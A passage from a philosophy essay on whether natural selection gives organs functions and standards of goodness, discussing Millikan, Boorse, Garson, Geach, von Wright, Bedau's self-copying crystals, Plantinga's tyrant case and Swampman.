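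The reply explains how a heart can have a function without receiving some mysterious property from its ancestors. But being a widow is also a matter of having a certain past, and a widow is not failing at being married. If having a function is only having a certain past, we still need to know why a heart that can't do what its ancestors did has *failed* and is not merely different from them. A selected-effects theorist can answer that "failed" means only that the heart cannot do the thing that explains why there are hearts. Davies's demand for a source then no longer applies, because the standard contains nothing beyond the history and the heart's present condition. Davies still seems to be right that such a standard has no authority over hearts.

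Davies also has to explain why nearly everyone thinks that organs can malfunction. Drawing on Hume, he says that we have seen many hearts pump in bodies like this one, so we expect this heart to pump too. When it doesn't, we mistake our disappointed expectation for a fault in the heart. Parsons complains that Davies hardly develops this idea, and some cases count against it. A vet who treats only pugs will come to expect laboured breathing, but she will still think that something is wrong with the dogs' airways. If Davies replies that her expectations come from dogs in general, he needs a reason for choosing dogs rather than pugs as the relevant group, and his reason can't be that dogs are supposed to breathe freely.

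If Davies is right on this point, every fact that Millikan appeals to is still true, and we have to give up only the further claim that the heart is "supposed to" pump. Davies's own theory includes those facts. On that theory, a population is a system with a capacity to evolve, and traits that helped their bearers to breed contributed to that capacity.

### Standards taken from averages

Expectations mostly follow frequencies, so frequencies could set the standard directly, without an observer. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, had already done this for medicine. His reference class is an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls between seven and nine. A part's normal function is what such parts typically contribute to their owners' survival and reproduction within that class. A member of the class is healthy if every internal part is ready to perform all its normal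 functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency, though Boorse adds a clause about the environment later in the paper.

The embryo's motionless heart is easily classed as defective on this definition, because hearts at that age typically pump and this one cannot, whatever its ancestors did. A departure from the average is not always a defect by Boorse's standard. An endurance athlete's slow pulse is not one, because Boorse considers how efficiently the heart serves survival and reproduction, and a part may be more efficient than usual. A haemophiliac whom everyone protects from injury still has a disease, because his blood is not ready to clot. Boorse also insists that the standard is free of values, so cowpox would still be a disease even if it saved a person's life during a smallpox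 epidemic.

However, the standard depends on several choices. Boorse concedes that only a convention can fix how far below average an ability must fall to fail the standard. He also thinks that a biologist's interests partly determine which goals count, and he chooses individual survival and reproduction because physiology texts seem to use those goals. The choice of reference class matters too. Many old men have an enlarged prostate, which doctors regard as a disease. The condition is unusual among men of all ages but typical among old men, and Boorse's definition compares old men with one another.

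The prostate is a mild example of the standard objection to statistical accounts. If a disorder spreads to everyone, the typical level of functioning falls with it, and the condition no longer counts as a disorder. Boorse replies that although nearly everyone has tooth decay, they don't have it in the same place, so each decayed spot still does worse than that spot typically does. This doesn't help with damage that is spread evenly, such as lung irritation from polluted air, so he added a clause that counts any limitation on functional ability caused by the environment as a disease, however common it is.

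The new clause does not obviously cover an inherited disorder. If a catastrophe left only a handful of human survivors, all carrying a gene for blindness, then after some generations every human being might be born blind. No environmental agent would have damaged anyone's eyes, and human eyes would no longer typically contribute anything by seeing, so they would be normal by Boorse's definition. On the selected-effects theory, they would still be for seeing, because of what earlier eyes did, and every one of them would be failing. This seems the better description of the first blind generations. Eventually, at least on versions of the theory that require recent selection, the eyes would become vestigial, like those of the cave-dwellers, and the standard would no longer apply. So a history of selection can set a standard that outlasts the loss of an ability in a whole population, though that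 standard is not permanent either.

Kraemer (2013), in *Statistical Theories of Functions and the Problem of Epidemic Disease*, offers a revised version of the statistical approach that he says can deal with universal disease. He defines the normal range of a trait as two standard deviations either side of the average effect in a reference class. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of cases fall below this range. He also lets a trait keep its function in generations where the occasion to perform it never arises, provided the trait *would* typically have performed it if the occasion had arisen. But a count of actual performances does not show what would have happened. Casini (2017), in *Malfunctions and Teleology*, reviews attempts to rescue the statistical approach and rejects them on similar grounds, arguing that functions depend on how traits would behave in the relevant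 situations, which figures about their typical behaviour do not capture.

If some repaired version succeeds, organs will have a standard they can fail to meet, but selection will not set it. Selection may still explain why most hearts pump well, and so why the average is what it is.

### When the history is complicated

Selected-effects theorists prefer history to averages because they hold that a selected function explains why the trait exists, which makes it the trait's real function and not just one useful effect among others. Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue in *Are Biological Traits Explained by Their 'Selected Effect' Functions?* that it often explains very little. One of the colleagues, Griffiths, had defended a selected-effects definition in 1993. They object that such definitions include only the occasions in a trait's history when it did better than its rivals. That is a fair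 summary if the trait did better more or less steadily until it took over. But in many histories it did better at some times and worse at others, and the pattern of successes and failures explains why the trait exists.

They begin with zebras. Suppose stripes spread because biting flies prefer plain coats. If the flies' preference is fixed, "stripes are for deterring flies" sums up the history well. But suppose the flies evolve to prefer whichever coat is most common. Striped zebras then get fewer bites only while stripes are rare, and if zebras are the flies' only hosts, stripes may attract more bites about half the time. The definition still gives stripes the function of deterring flies, but it omits that stripes worked because they were rare.

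The zebra story is only a hypothetical case, but the Gouldian finch of northern Australia provides a real one. Red-headed finches have higher levels of testosterone and stress hormones, and they drive black-headed finches away from nest holes. Black-headed finches fight less and put more into raising their young. In the wild there are about three black-headed birds to every red-headed one, and biologists explain this with a model called the Hawk-Dove game. Two "hawks" fight over a resource worth V at a cost of C to the loser, so each can expect (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a "dove" takes everything, and two doves share. If a fraction p of the birds are hawks, the average payoffs are

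- for a hawk, p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and
- for a dove, (1 − p)V/2.

Hawks and doves do equally well when p = V/C. If the harm from losing a fight is four times the benefit of the nest hole, the population settles at one hawk in four. With more hawks than that, hawks fight each other too often and doves do better.

The selected function of the red-headed birds' hormones is to defeat rivals for nest holes. According to Christie and colleagues, this does not explain why a quarter of the birds have high hormone levels, or why the black-headed birds have not disappeared. It does not even fully explain why any red-headed birds exist, because in the more detailed models a population of only red-headed finches collapses.

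Kingsbury (2023) replies that Christie and colleagues have changed the question. Their definition is meant to explain how common a trait is in a population, whereas Millikan and Neander wanted to explain why a particular animal has it. A particular red-headed finch has high testosterone partly because high testosterone helped its ancestors win nest holes and breed. This explanation is incomplete, as causal explanations generally are, but it is not false. She applies the same reasoning to peppered moths, for which selection changed when soot arrived and again when the air cleared. Dark and pale wings both have the function of camouflage, but at any given time the surroundings prevent one of them from performing it.

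Kingsbury's answer is also convincing for a plant that spreads its risks. Some annual plants produce seeds that sprout in different years, so that a drought cannot kill them all. In an example from Christie and colleagues, a plant that takes the risk has a reproductive output of 1 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, while a cautious plant has 0.71 in both. The risk-taker has the higher average, 0.75, but growth multiplies from year to year. Over one good year and one bad one, the risk-taker's line changes by a factor of 1 × 0.5, or 0.5, and the cautious line by 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.504. No account that mentions only good years, or only droughts, can explain why caution spread. Kingsbury assigns the function to the strategy, not to the single seed. The function of spreading the seeds over several years is to keep the line going when the weather varies, which covers both kinds of year.

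Cummins had denied that selection explains why a particular animal has its heart. Griffiths and Garson both responded by explaining populations instead, but Kingsbury returns to individuals and so faces this difficulty. Christie and colleagues also anticipated the weaker claim that a function only partly explains why a trait exists. They say that if a function need only have *some* bearing on why a trait exists, rival theories qualify too, including the organisational account, on which functions are contributions to a system's present self-maintenance. They add that even the sound of the heart might qualify, since stethoscopes have saved lives.

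Kingsbury can resist this last step up to a point, because selection needs inherited differences. Holding up spectacles is not a function of noses, because noseless people never had fewer children as a result of being unable to wear them. But she is prepared to accept many more functions than we usually recognise. Matthewson (2020), in *Does Proper Function Come in Degrees?*, points out that selection can be strong or weak, whereas we usually think that a thing either has a function or doesn't. Selection for hairs in the nostrils, for example, has been far weaker than selection for the cell channel whose failure causes cystic fibrosis. Kingsbury suggests that any amount of selection, however slight, is enough for a full function. If louder hearts ever gave some of our ancestors a tiny inherited advantage, then there is a standard of loudness for hearts, and a quiet heart may fail to meet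 it, though few doctors would care.

Christie and colleagues accept that selected functions can explain traits whose history was simple enough. If they are right about traits with more complicated histories, most of those traits will still have selected functions, and we can still say when a trait fails to perform one. But we lose the reason to treat that function as the *proper* measure of the trait, because it no longer explains the trait better than its rivals do. The argument hardly affects the heart, since pumping blood helped our ancestors no matter how many other animals had hearts that pumped. It has more force against the beaver's tail slap, because slapping helps only if other beavers flee at the sound, and fleeing helps only if slaps tend to go with danger. Each habit was therefore part of the environment in which selection acted on the other. Christie and colleagues think that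 signals generally evolve in this way, which is awkward for philosophers who wanted selected functions mainly to explain representation. Kingsbury could reply that earlier slaps did get beavers to safety, and that this beaver slaps partly because they did.

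## Whether a thing that performs its function well is thereby good

Even if selection sets a standard, so that a heart that cannot pump has failed at something, the claim that a heart that pumps well is a *good* heart is a further one. Burelli makes this further claim about everything with a selected function. Whether he is justified depends partly on how "good" works before a noun.

### "Good" and the noun after it

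In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach compares "red car" with "good car". If one person sees that a distant object is red and a sharper-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car, together they can establish that it is a red car. They can't establish that it is a good car in the same way, because neither can see that it is good before knowing what it is. "Big" works like "good", since a big flea is an animal but not a big animal. Geach concludes that nothing is simply good or bad, and that a thing can only be a good or bad so-and-so.

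Geach was arguing partly against a group of Oxford moral philosophers who thought that "good" serves mainly to commend. They argued that a good knife and a good stomach have hardly any features in common, so if "good" described things, it would have to mean something different each time. Its constant meaning must therefore be the commendation. Geach replies that "square of" is not ambiguous, even though the square of 2 is double 2 and the square of 3 is treble 3. Once we have the number, its square is settled. In the same way, once we know what a knife is, it is settled what a good knife is, whatever anyone's tastes. Nor does "good" always commend, since people who call a man a good burglar are not usually recommending him.

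R. M. Hare, a leading member of the Oxford group, replied the following year that Geach had relied on nouns of a special sort. He called a word "functional" if we cannot fully explain its meaning without saying what the thing is for or supposed to do. An auger is a tool for boring holes in wood, so anyone who understands the word knows roughly what a good auger must do. But a person can fully understand "sunset" without knowing which sunsets are good. Hare thought that "man" was not a functional word either, and Geach had admitted that getting from "man" to "good man" is much harder than getting from "knife" to "good knife".

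Before Harvey, people understood the word "heart" without knowing that hearts pump blood around the body, so it is doubtful that "heart" is a functional word in Hare's sense. Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the idea, in *Normativity* (2008), suits the selected-effects theory better because it concerns kinds of things, not the meanings of words. She argues that for some kinds, such as toasters, being a thing of that kind sets the standard for being a good one. Pebbles have no such standard, so nothing is a good pebble, though a pebble may be good for skimming across a pond. If being a heart is partly a matter of what earlier hearts were selected for, then hearts could be like toasters in this respect, even if nobody knew what a good heart does until the seventeenth century.

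### Burelli's knives, hearts, assassins and soldiers

Burelli defends the step from function to goodness, which he calls "functional normativity", with examples. A knife that can't cut is not a good knife, even if it is light, durable and handsome. The ability to cut is not a moral quality, and in a microwave oven it would be a fault. Hitler's heart was a good heart if it pumped his blood well, even though others had reason to wish it were a bad one.

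In Burelli's next two examples, the functional standard conflicts with morality. If the function of an assassin is to kill people on demand, a good assassin kills efficiently, and no good person can be a good assassin. Burelli thinks that morality clearly takes precedence here and that there should be no assassins. He finds soldiers a harder case. He says that the German army in the Second World War had many good soldiers, although its cause was repugnant, and that a man who observes every law of war but is hopeless at fighting is not a good soldier. If morality forbids all harm to other people, no good person can be a good soldier either. But many people would still want there to be soldiers, because states need them to survive. Burelli concludes that a functional standard can take precedence over a moral one.

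A critic may say that the argument is moral after all, and that we accept the soldier's standard and reject the assassin's because we approve of soldiering. Burelli answers that a man who fights well in an unjust war is still a good soldier in the technical sense, and that a good assassin might be useful in a good cause, such as killing Hitler. This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the standard itself is moral, but it does not explain why the soldier's standard should ever outweigh morality. On Burelli's account, assassins and soldiers both have functions, and both can be good of their kind. They differ because people need soldiers to survive, so if anything outweighs morality here, it is the value of survival.

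Another worry is that every function will bring its own kind of normativity, and functions are almost unlimited in number. Burelli replies that functional normativity is a single category with many instances, just as prudence is one category although it recommends different things to different people.

A more serious difficulty is that most of these examples rely very little on selection. We know what a good assassin is because we know what assassins do, and Burelli does not explain how killing on demand led to the spread of assassins. Geach's good burglar needs no such explanation. The knife has its function because its maker wanted something that cuts. So the examples give good grounds for thinking that being good of its kind does not depend on morality, but only the heart can show that a history of selection is enough to make something good of its kind, because it is the only example with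 a function that nobody intended.

### What "this is a good drill" is about

Even for tools, philosophers disagree about what such a judgement evaluates. On Franssen's analysis, calling something a good drill means that its features give a person who wants to make a hole a reason to use it, and calling it malfunctioning means that they give such a person a reason not to. The drill is the grammatical subject, but the norm concerns what people have reason to do.

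Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, argues against Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy that some norms are about artifacts themselves. Raz and Dancy hold that all norms concern agents' reasons. On Dancy's view, "a knife ought to be sharp" is not normative unless it favours some action, such as an engineer's making sharp knives. One defence of such a view is that these sentences merely express expectations. Vaesen replies that a dropped pen "ought" to fall, but we wouldn't call it a bad pen if it stayed in the air, whereas we would if it released no ink when we tried to write with it. And a driver who finds that he left his headlights on all night can say that his car ought to start while fully expecting that it won't.

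Vaesen also considers the suggestion that the norm is about what the designer ought to have done. A car that no longer starts because it is old is malfunctioning and is a poor means of transport, but its designer need not have done anything wrong, since nobody knows how to build a car that lasts forever. This is a good objection to tracing every fault in a thing to a fault in its maker. It has less force against Franssen, because an old car that won't start still gives its owner a reason to travel some other way.

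Vaesen himself holds that such norms are conditional. If a machine is to count as an adding machine, then it ought to produce eleven when someone enters seven and four. He thinks that this "ought" is normative, but he also says that it matters little whether artifact norms are *genuinely* so, as long as the concept helps us to understand engineering. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, is more definite about where the "ought" comes from. He holds that there are objective facts about how even a worn-out light bulb ought to behave, and that these facts rest on the justified beliefs, intentions and communications of competent designers, or on a use that has become standard. The physical structure of an electric guitar does not alone settle whether its function is to play tunes or to smash loudspeakers, since it is equally capable of both.

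These accounts are hard to extend to hearts. Franssen's analysis does work for donor hearts, as it does for drills, because a transplant surgeon choosing between two hearts has a reason to use the good one. But nobody chose a wild fox's heart, the fox does not use it as a carpenter uses a drill, and no designer had beliefs about what it should do. If "the fox has a good heart" is still an evaluation, it must be an evaluation of the heart, or of what the heart does for the fox, just as Vaesen thinks such judgements about artifacts are evaluations of the artifact.

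### What "good heart" adds

A selected-effects theorist could define a good heart as one that does, to a high degree, what earlier hearts were selected for doing. A sceptic will say that this definition contains nothing evaluative, because it refers only to a history and a measurement. Anyone who knew both could stop using the word "good" without losing information.

The theorist can reply that the same is true of every judgement of this form. In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright describes a man who is carving meat and wants the slices to be as smooth as possible. When this man says that one knife is better than another, he means that it cuts more smoothly, and he can be wrong about that. If a judgement that can be restated in this way were not an evaluation, then calling a knife, a watch or a runner good would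 not be an evaluation either. The sceptic may accept that, but she is then objecting to goodness of a kind in general, not to selected functions in particular.

Von Wright separates what a sentence like "This knife is better" means from what people use it for. It may mean only that the knife cuts more smoothly, but people seldom say it just to describe a knife. Often they are commending it, and there is no point in commending a knife to someone who has nothing to cut. Geach similarly observes that calling something a good knife influences a person's choice only if he wants a knife, although it is no accident that people who want knives normally choose the ones they think are good.

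Smooth cutting counts in a knife's favour because the carver wants smooth slices. If nobody wanted anything, "it cuts smoothly" would only describe the blade. "Good heart" sounds like praise because we usually want our hearts to pump, but the praise seems to come from that want and not from the history of selection. Selection has no wants, so it can't take the place of the carver's wants when we evaluate a fox's heart.

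Whether "good heart" is then an evaluation depends on whether Geach or the Oxford philosophers are right. If Geach is right, we can properly call a stomach good without commending it, and a heart that performs its function well is a good heart in the same sense that an efficient assassin is a good assassin. If an evaluation has to commend, the selected function at most provides a criterion for people who already value pumping. Geach's view seems closer to how people talk about organs, but it makes Burelli's conclusion modest, because it lets us rank hearts as better and worse without implying that a better heart is better to have.

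One of Burelli's own examples suggests that "good heart" often means more than this. He imagines that we move to a planet with strange laws of gravity, where pumping blood damages the body. The heart's function would still be to pump blood. By his definition, the best hearts there would be the ones that pumped most effectively, even though they might also do the most damage to their owners. Cardiologists on that planet probably would not call those hearts good.

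In *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, the next chapter of his book, von Wright argues that an organ is bad because it harms the creature that has it, by causing pain or by frustrating its needs and wants. The harm is part of the organ's badness, not a symptom of it. A good organ is simply one that is all right and gives no cause for complaint, so a deformed heart that works as well as any other is not a bad heart. If von Wright is right, calling a heart good does mean more than that it does what hearts were selected for, but the additional meaning concerns the animal's welfare.

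Von Wright's account also faces a difficult case, in which an organ performs far below the normal level but its owner feels no pain and has no wish to do any of the things it prevents. Von Wright hesitates, then says that if we call the organ bad, we do so only because most people have such wishes and would suffer from the same deficiency. A selected-effects theorist can say more directly that the organ performs its function badly.

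The theory also ranks things that do not work at all, and puts the heart that never beat at the bottom. Von Wright's account of tools leaves such things unranked. He holds that nothing is a knife unless it can cut, so a blade that can't cut anything is not even a poor knife.

### How much blood is enough

To rank hearts by how well they pump, we need to know what pumping *well* is. Pumping more blood is not always pumping better. An adult's heart pumps about five litres a minute at rest and can pump twenty or more in hard exercise. A heart that pumps only two litres a minute at rest is usually in serious trouble, but a resting output of ten litres can also be a sign of illness. Severe anaemia, an overactive thyroid gland or an abnormal connection between an artery and a vein can all raise the output, and the extra work can eventually lead to high-output heart failure.

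The user of a knife decides what counts as cutting well. One person wants smooth slices of meat and another wants to open the pages of a book, and von Wright argues that "good knife" makes sense only once we know how the user wants the job done. The manufacturer of a mechanical pump can specify its flow rate in advance, but a heart has no specification, and the description "selected for pumping blood" does not include a number of litres.

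The best response for a selected-effects theorist is to describe the selected effect more precisely. Ancestral hearts helped animals by supplying roughly as much blood as the body needed, which is more when an animal runs and less when it sleeps, rather than by pumping as much as possible. If that is what hearts were selected for, the function explains why more is not always better. Five litres a minute is also just what a body of ordinary size typically needs at rest, so a small woman's heart may pump four and be doing its job perfectly.

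Hundertmark (2026) argues in *What Health Is* that a heart that pumps reliably but uses many times the usual amount of energy is not fully functional, and neither is a pineal gland that secretes large amounts of melatonin at all hours. Both do what they are for, but one has a harmful side effect and the other does it at the wrong times. He proposes that selection favours a trait for a whole profile of dispositions, which includes those that helped the trait to spread and excludes any that would have prevented it from spreading. A heart that used three times as much energy would have been at a severe disadvantage, so economy is part of the standard for hearts. Any improvement beyond the profile is enhancement, not better health. Past selection fixes this threshold, so it doesn't change with the population, unlike the typical efficiency that Boorse required.

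This threshold may not be precise enough to determine which hearts are good. Whether a fault would have prevented a trait from spreading depends on what the trait was competing with. Suppose that ancestral hearts wasted 10 per cent of their energy and spread because rival hearts wasted 20 per cent. A heart that wasted 15 per cent would also have spread against those rivals. If we therefore count it as fully functional, the standard is lower than what the ancestral hearts achieved. If we allow only 10 per cent waste, a heart that wastes 11 per cent falls short, and most of us will have organs that fall short in some way.

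Hundertmark accepts that most people have slightly dysfunctional traits, so he adds a practical notion of health, on which an organism is healthy if it has the design abilities that are *important to it*, given its preferences and objective needs. This is sensible, but it means that whether a shortfall is trivial or serious depends partly on what matters to the organism, and not only on the history of selection.

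Selection may support claims that one thing is better than another more easily than claims that a thing is good. Von Wright notes that "sharp" is vague but "sharper" is not, so it can be clear which of two knives is better even when it is unclear whether either is good. Similarly, it may be a fact that one sort of heart served our ancestors better than another in the conditions they lived in, even if nothing in their history determines how well a heart must work to be good.

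### Norms that nobody set

The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that some levels of performance are adequate for fulfilling a function even though nobody set them. He calls these "natural norms". Vicente reports in *Burge on representation and biological function* that such a norm applies whether or not anyone has accepted it, and whatever attitude anyone takes to it or to the function. This position lies between description and value. To say that a heart's output is adequate is to say more than how many litres it pumps, but it does not imply that anyone should be pleased about it. Five litres a minute at rest is adequate for most healthy adults. It may be inadequate for someone with severe anaemia, whose blood carries much less oxygen, whether or not a doctor has ever measured the output.

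Burge thinks that some natural norms do not come from selection. In one of his examples, an animal runs away whenever it hears a sound nearby. He takes it to be representing danger, usually wrongly, although running away may keep it alive. Selection favours the running, and the accuracy of the representation matters only so far as it affects what the animal does. Burge concludes that representing accurately is a non-biological function with its own norm.

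Vicente grants that accuracy and usefulness do not always go together, but he does not think Burge's conclusion follows. Borrowing from Dretske, he argues that a single process of selection can give a state in the animal two functions, to cause flight and to indicate sudden changes in the surroundings. The state can then perform one function while failing at the other. On either view, we cannot say whether the animal has a good alarm system until we know whether we are judging it by its accuracy or its effects.

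The same question arises for the heart, because performance is always adequate *for* something. Burge's norms could supply the threshold that selection leaves vague, but only once we say what a heart's pumping has to be adequate for. Reproduction and survival are both reasonable answers, and they can require different levels of performance. In salmon species that die after spawning, a heart that fails a week after the eggs are laid was adequate for reproduction but not for living another year.

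## Selection without value, and value without selection

The selected-effects theory defines function without reference to goodness. Garson counts this as a merit, but supporters of value-laden teleology think it is why the theory fails. Most of the argument relies on imagined cases in which something has a history of selection but no apparent purpose, or the reverse.

### Crystals in a lifeless world

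In *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, Mark Bedau (1991) imagines a lifeless world in which a population of crystals undergoes natural selection. The idea has some basis in chemistry. A clay crystal grows in layers, and a new layer can repeat the irregularities of the one beneath it. When the crystal breaks, its fragments can seed new crystals with the same irregularities. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clays copying themselves this way came before the first genes.

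Suppose one irregularity makes crystals brittle. Brittle crystals cleave more easily than tough ones and so leave more seeds, and in each round of growth and breakage they multiply 1.1 times as fast. If the two types start out equally common, the brittle share of the population after n rounds is 1.1ⁿ/(1.1ⁿ + 1), which is 72 per cent after ten rounds, 87 per cent after twenty and 99 per cent after fifty.

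The brittle crystals meet all of Millikan's conditions for a proper function. Each grew from a fragment of an earlier brittle crystal and took over its irregularity, so it is a copy. The earlier crystals cleaved easily because of that irregularity, and the present crystal exists because they cleaved. The theory also separates the function from side effects. If the irregularity also makes crystals cloudy, there was selection for cleaving but only selection of cloudiness. On this theory, then, cleaving is the proper function of the irregularity, and a brittle crystal that stays whole has failed to do what it is supposed to do. Hardly anyone would say that the crystal has failed. Garson, who defends the selected-effects theory, agrees that there is nothing wrong with a crystal that doesn't cleave.

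Neander's definition avoids this result because it covers only parts of organisms that express a genotype. Other versions could add that only parts of living things have functions, a condition Anthony Nguyen considers on the theory's behalf in *A Functional Naturalism*. This would exclude the crystals, but the condition looks ad hoc without a reason for it. Bedau's reason is that living things, unlike crystals, can be better or worse off. The condition might not exclude them, though, since Bedau later defended a view of life on which crystals of this kind count as alive. Nguyen calls that view extremely controversial and sets it aside.

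A selected-effects theorist could also accept that the crystals have functions. Pierrick Bourrat has suggested treating rocks this way, as a genuine but uninteresting case. If the theory is a theoretical definition, as Millikan intended, it can overrule some of our intuitions. Garson agrees that it is a theoretical definition but thinks this reply concedes too much, because a definition of the process behind biologists' talk of functions should at least roughly fit that talk. Biologists ascribe proper functions to hearts, male jealousy and the V-formation of flying birds, but not to clouds, hurricanes or clay crystals. If a definition departs widely from this pattern, that is evidence that it picks out the wrong thing.

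### Neurons and eroding rocks

Garson has a special reason to deny functions to lifeless things, because his version of the theory is broader than Millikan's. Neurons do not have offspring, but one may outlast its neighbours because of something it does. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one, so that the piercing cry persists and other habits fade. Garson thinks that in both cases something has acquired a new function by a kind of selection, without a lineage of copies. His generalized selected-effects theory therefore defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction, *or its differential retention*, in a population. He argues that the original theory was supported by its ability to explain why traits exist and how they can malfunction, and that the generalized theory explains both without arbitrarily requiring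 copying.

Rocks on a beach raise the problem. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness has caused differential retention. Yet withstanding the waves is not the purpose of a rock's hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson's first answer was that the rocks are not a population, because members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving, reproducing or persisting, and how fast one rock erodes makes no difference to the others.

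Garson's critics then changed the rock example. Neander suggested a pile in which the waves grind the stones together, so that hard ones wear down soft ones. Garson replied that each stone in the pile affects only its neighbours, whereas the members of a population interact with many others. Peter Schulte answered with the example of a rockfall, in which the stones keep smashing into one another as they roll, and Brandon Conley used stones in a rock tumbler.

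Schulte also proposed a remedy: requiring competition. When two mice run for the same pellet of food, the faster one harms the slower by doing what benefits itself. A hard stone that grinds down a soft one gains nothing by it and wears down a little too. Garson accepts the idea behind this but not Schulte's wording, which would also cover an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it. He thinks competitors must compete *over* something, and he sees no reason to exclude cooperation. He therefore defines a population as individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because, by using some common resource, they affect each other's ability to use it. The stones in the tumbler share no resource, so they have no functions.

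Garson hoped that the appeal to populations would also help the traditional theory with Bedau's crystals, but it is not clear that it does. Crystals of the same clay in one pool grow from the same dissolved minerals, and whatever one crystal takes up is no longer available to the rest. They seem to affect one another's prospects through a common resource, as the definition requires. Garson could answer that a crystal doesn't *use* minerals as an animal uses water. But it is hard to explain the difference without saying that the water keeps the animal alive or does it good, and he would then be excluding the crystals by appeal to life or value rather than to populations.

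### What the marble lacks

Bedau's own explanation is that nothing in the crystals' world is good for anything. He supports this with a parallel problem about goals. Theories inspired by cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, hold that a system is directed at a goal if it tends to reach a certain state from many starting points and to return there after a disturbance. For example, a mammal's kidneys and muscles together keep its blood at about 90 per cent water in this way. But a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom from any side, and nobody thinks it has a goal.

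Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* shows, with a series of increasingly absurd pendulums, that making a system more complicated does not give it a goal. One pendulum, which has no more of a goal than the marble, has a steel bob hanging from a rubber band above an electromagnet, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau then keeps the marble's movements the same but adds a beneficiary. He imagines an animal that balances using an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and people who set a marble in a bowl on a surface to test how stable it is. In both cases the marble has a function. Bedau concludes that value was at least part of what was missing from the original example. In his sense of value, which isn't specifically ethical, water is good for a plant because the plant has interests of its own, which don't depend on what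 anyone else wants from it, and water promotes them. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

Both examples, however, add more than a beneficiary, since the animal's organ presumably evolved and the people with the bowl chose it for a purpose. A selected-effects theorist can therefore say that selection or design, rather than the benefit, gave the marble its function. To tell the two explanations apart, we need an organ that benefits its owner but has no history of selection, or one that has such a history but does its owner no good.

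In another paper, "Where's the Good in Teleology?" (1992), Bedau distinguishes three grades of teleology according to how closely the good is bound up with the explanation. In outline:

1. A thing does B, doing B contributes to C, and C is good.
2. The thing does B *because* doing B contributes to C, and C is good.
3. The thing does B because doing B contributes to C *and because C is good*.

Heart sounds reach only the first grade. They help doctors, but hearts do not thump because thumping helps doctors. Pumping appears to reach the second, since hearts pump because earlier hearts circulated blood by pumping, and circulation is good for the animal. A woman who waters a plant because she sees that water would do it good is an example of the third. Cleaving crystals do not reach even the first grade, because nothing good comes of their cleaving, even though the explanation for the cleaving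 has the right form.

Natural selection alone probably never reaches the third grade. Hearts spread because animals with good circulation left more young, and this explanation, like that of the crystals, would hold even if leaving young were not good for anything. The exception would be if an animal's good consists in surviving and reproducing, since the explanation would then already mention something good. Otherwise, whether the effect is good is a separate condition from its history of selection. Selected-effects theorists could add to their definition the condition that the effect is good for something. The definition would then involve value, but because of the added condition and not because of selection.

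The proposal can be accused of circularity, because one familiar account explains a plant's good by what the plant's parts are for. Bedau answers that a value-centred theory of purpose can be combined with other accounts of the good, and that even a circular account can be informative if it shows how two ideas are connected. That may be enough for a theory of teleology, but it does not help settle whether selection gives plants a good of their own, since a theory that takes the plant's good for granted cannot explain where that good comes from.

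### The tyrant's victims

Alvin Plantinga attacks selected-effects theories for a different reason. He argues that knowledge depends on proper function, and he thinks that no naturalistic theory can explain what proper function is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, he thinks that some beliefs are true merely by accident partly because the mind did not form them as its "design plan" specifies. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he asks us to imagine a tyrant like Hitler whose scientists induce a mutation in some of his victims. The mutation damages their visual system so badly that they see little but a green haze, and it causes them constant pain. The tyrant's men kill those in the population without the mutation before they can have children. After some generations, nearly everyone left has the damaged visual system because it kept their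 ancestors alive.

The selected-effects theory seems to imply that these visual systems are working as they are supposed to, and that a surgeon who restored someone's sight would be causing a malfunction. Plantinga used this to help argue that only a divine designer could give organs proper functions. But the case can also support Bedau's view, since our objection to the supposed function is that performing it is so bad for the victims.

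What selection favoured depends on how the tyrant's men choose whom to spare. If they test for the mutated gene, the pain and the haze only accompany what saves people, as the weight of a polar bear's coat accompanies its warmth. Plantinga's example works only if the men look for the pain or the poor sight itself. Even then, the victims' eyes descend from eyes that spread because they could see, so for some generations the visual system may have both the old function and the new one. Garson allows such conflicts, as when evolution selected the brain's reward system for pursuing things like food and sex, but learning may select it for pursuing cocaine instead. On this view, the surgeon restores one function and destroys another. She can't use the theory to decide which of them matters, but she already knows, because sight is good for her patients and constant pain is bad for them.

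The case is less useful to Bedau than the crystals are. The damaged system keeps its owner alive as long as the tyrant rules, and Bedau requires only that a function confer *some* good, not that it be best overall. His own account may therefore give the damaged system the same unwelcome function.

Cancer is a better example, and a real one. The cells of a tumour copy themselves and mutate, and those that divide faster or escape the immune system leave more descendants. By Millikan's conditions, the traits that help them do so have proper functions, although performing those functions is bad for the patient. This result is not merely a product of the definition, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is a practice of describing how disease processes such as cancer normally function. A value theorist can reply that a tumour cell is alive and that spreading is good *for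 the cell*. Then she has to accept that tumours have interests and that oncologists work against them. She may be willing to, but the reply attributes interests so widely that it is no longer obvious why having them should matter.

### Organs without ancestors

The usual example of an organ with a benefit and no history comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and carries on with Davidson's work. Davidson was writing about thought, and he held that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by his words. Others have applied the story to organs. Swampman would die without his heart, but it has no selected function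 because it has no history of selection.

Millikan had already accepted this consequence for her own accidental double. If one of Swampman's heart valves leaks, repairing it still does him good. Anyone who says the valve has also failed to do what it was supposed to do must be relying on a standard that does not come from selection, and the harm to Swampman is an obvious candidate.

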